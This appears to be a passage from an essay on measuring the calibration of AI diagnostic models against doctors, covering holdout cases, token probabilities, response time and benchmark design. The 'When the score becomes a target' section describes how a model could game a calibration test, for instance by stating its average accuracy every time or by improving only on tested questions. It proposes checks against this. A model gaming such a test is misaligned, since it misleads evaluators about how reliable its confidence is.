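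Nori and colleagues kept their 56 newest cases out of development, partly to check for memorization, since many appeared after the models' training data ended. This is a sensible check on accuracy but a small sample for measuring calibration, because a system that is right 83% of the time would make only nine or ten errors. A few marking mistakes could then change the calibration estimate a lot. Nori and colleagues used a model to mark the diagnoses, and when it disagreed with physicians, it had usually marked a correct diagnosis as wrong.

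### Hesitation and token probabilities

A doctor may feel that a diagnosis came slowly or doesn't quite fit. Researchers can time her answer, but they can't record the feeling. With many models they can read the token probabilities, and with open models they can also record internal activity. The comparison still works if evaluators compare the doctor's stated confidence with the model's stated confidence. A model's token probabilities may separate right answers from wrong ones better than a doctor's stated confidence does, but that doesn't show that the model is better at expressing doubt.

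Token probabilities may also become less useful as models change. Moran and Whiting avoided them because some companies don't release them in full, and because a reasoning model's written reasoning largely determines its final answer. Once the reasoning has concluded that the answer is B, the probability of "B" may be close to 100% even if the argument was weak. Having the model reason through the question several times avoids this problem, because its reasoning can differ each time.

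Response time is a poor guide to how much a chatbot knows. Steyvers and Peters note that people use response time to judge how much someone else knows. A chatbot's delay depends partly on the length of its answer and how busy the servers are, so a user who reads it as hesitation may be misled.

### When the score becomes a target

Doctors have little reason to practise for a vignette study, but a developer whose model scores badly on a public calibration test can train the next version to do better on it. If the test reports only expected calibration error, the developer can improve the score by training a model that, like Model A, states its average accuracy every time.

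Training a model for calibration is legitimate in itself. Kalai and colleagues want developers to do it, and propose adding confidence targets to the main tests so that honest behaviour earns the most points. But calibration training has so far carried over only partly to new subjects. If a model improves only on the tested questions, a public test that was fair at first could become misleading. Using new questions that the developer has never seen would protect against this, and so would reporting accuracy and AUROC alongside calibration.

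Confidence targets allow a further check, in which an evaluator asks the same questions with a target of 50% and again with a target of 90%. The model should be between 50% and 90% sure of the answers it gives at the lower target but withholds at the higher one, so between 50% and 90% of them should be right. If 95% are right, the model is too cautious at the higher target, and if only 30% are, it is too willing to answer at the lower one. A model that has only learned to abstain at the usual target will withhold much the same answers both times, so hardly any answers will fall between the two targets.
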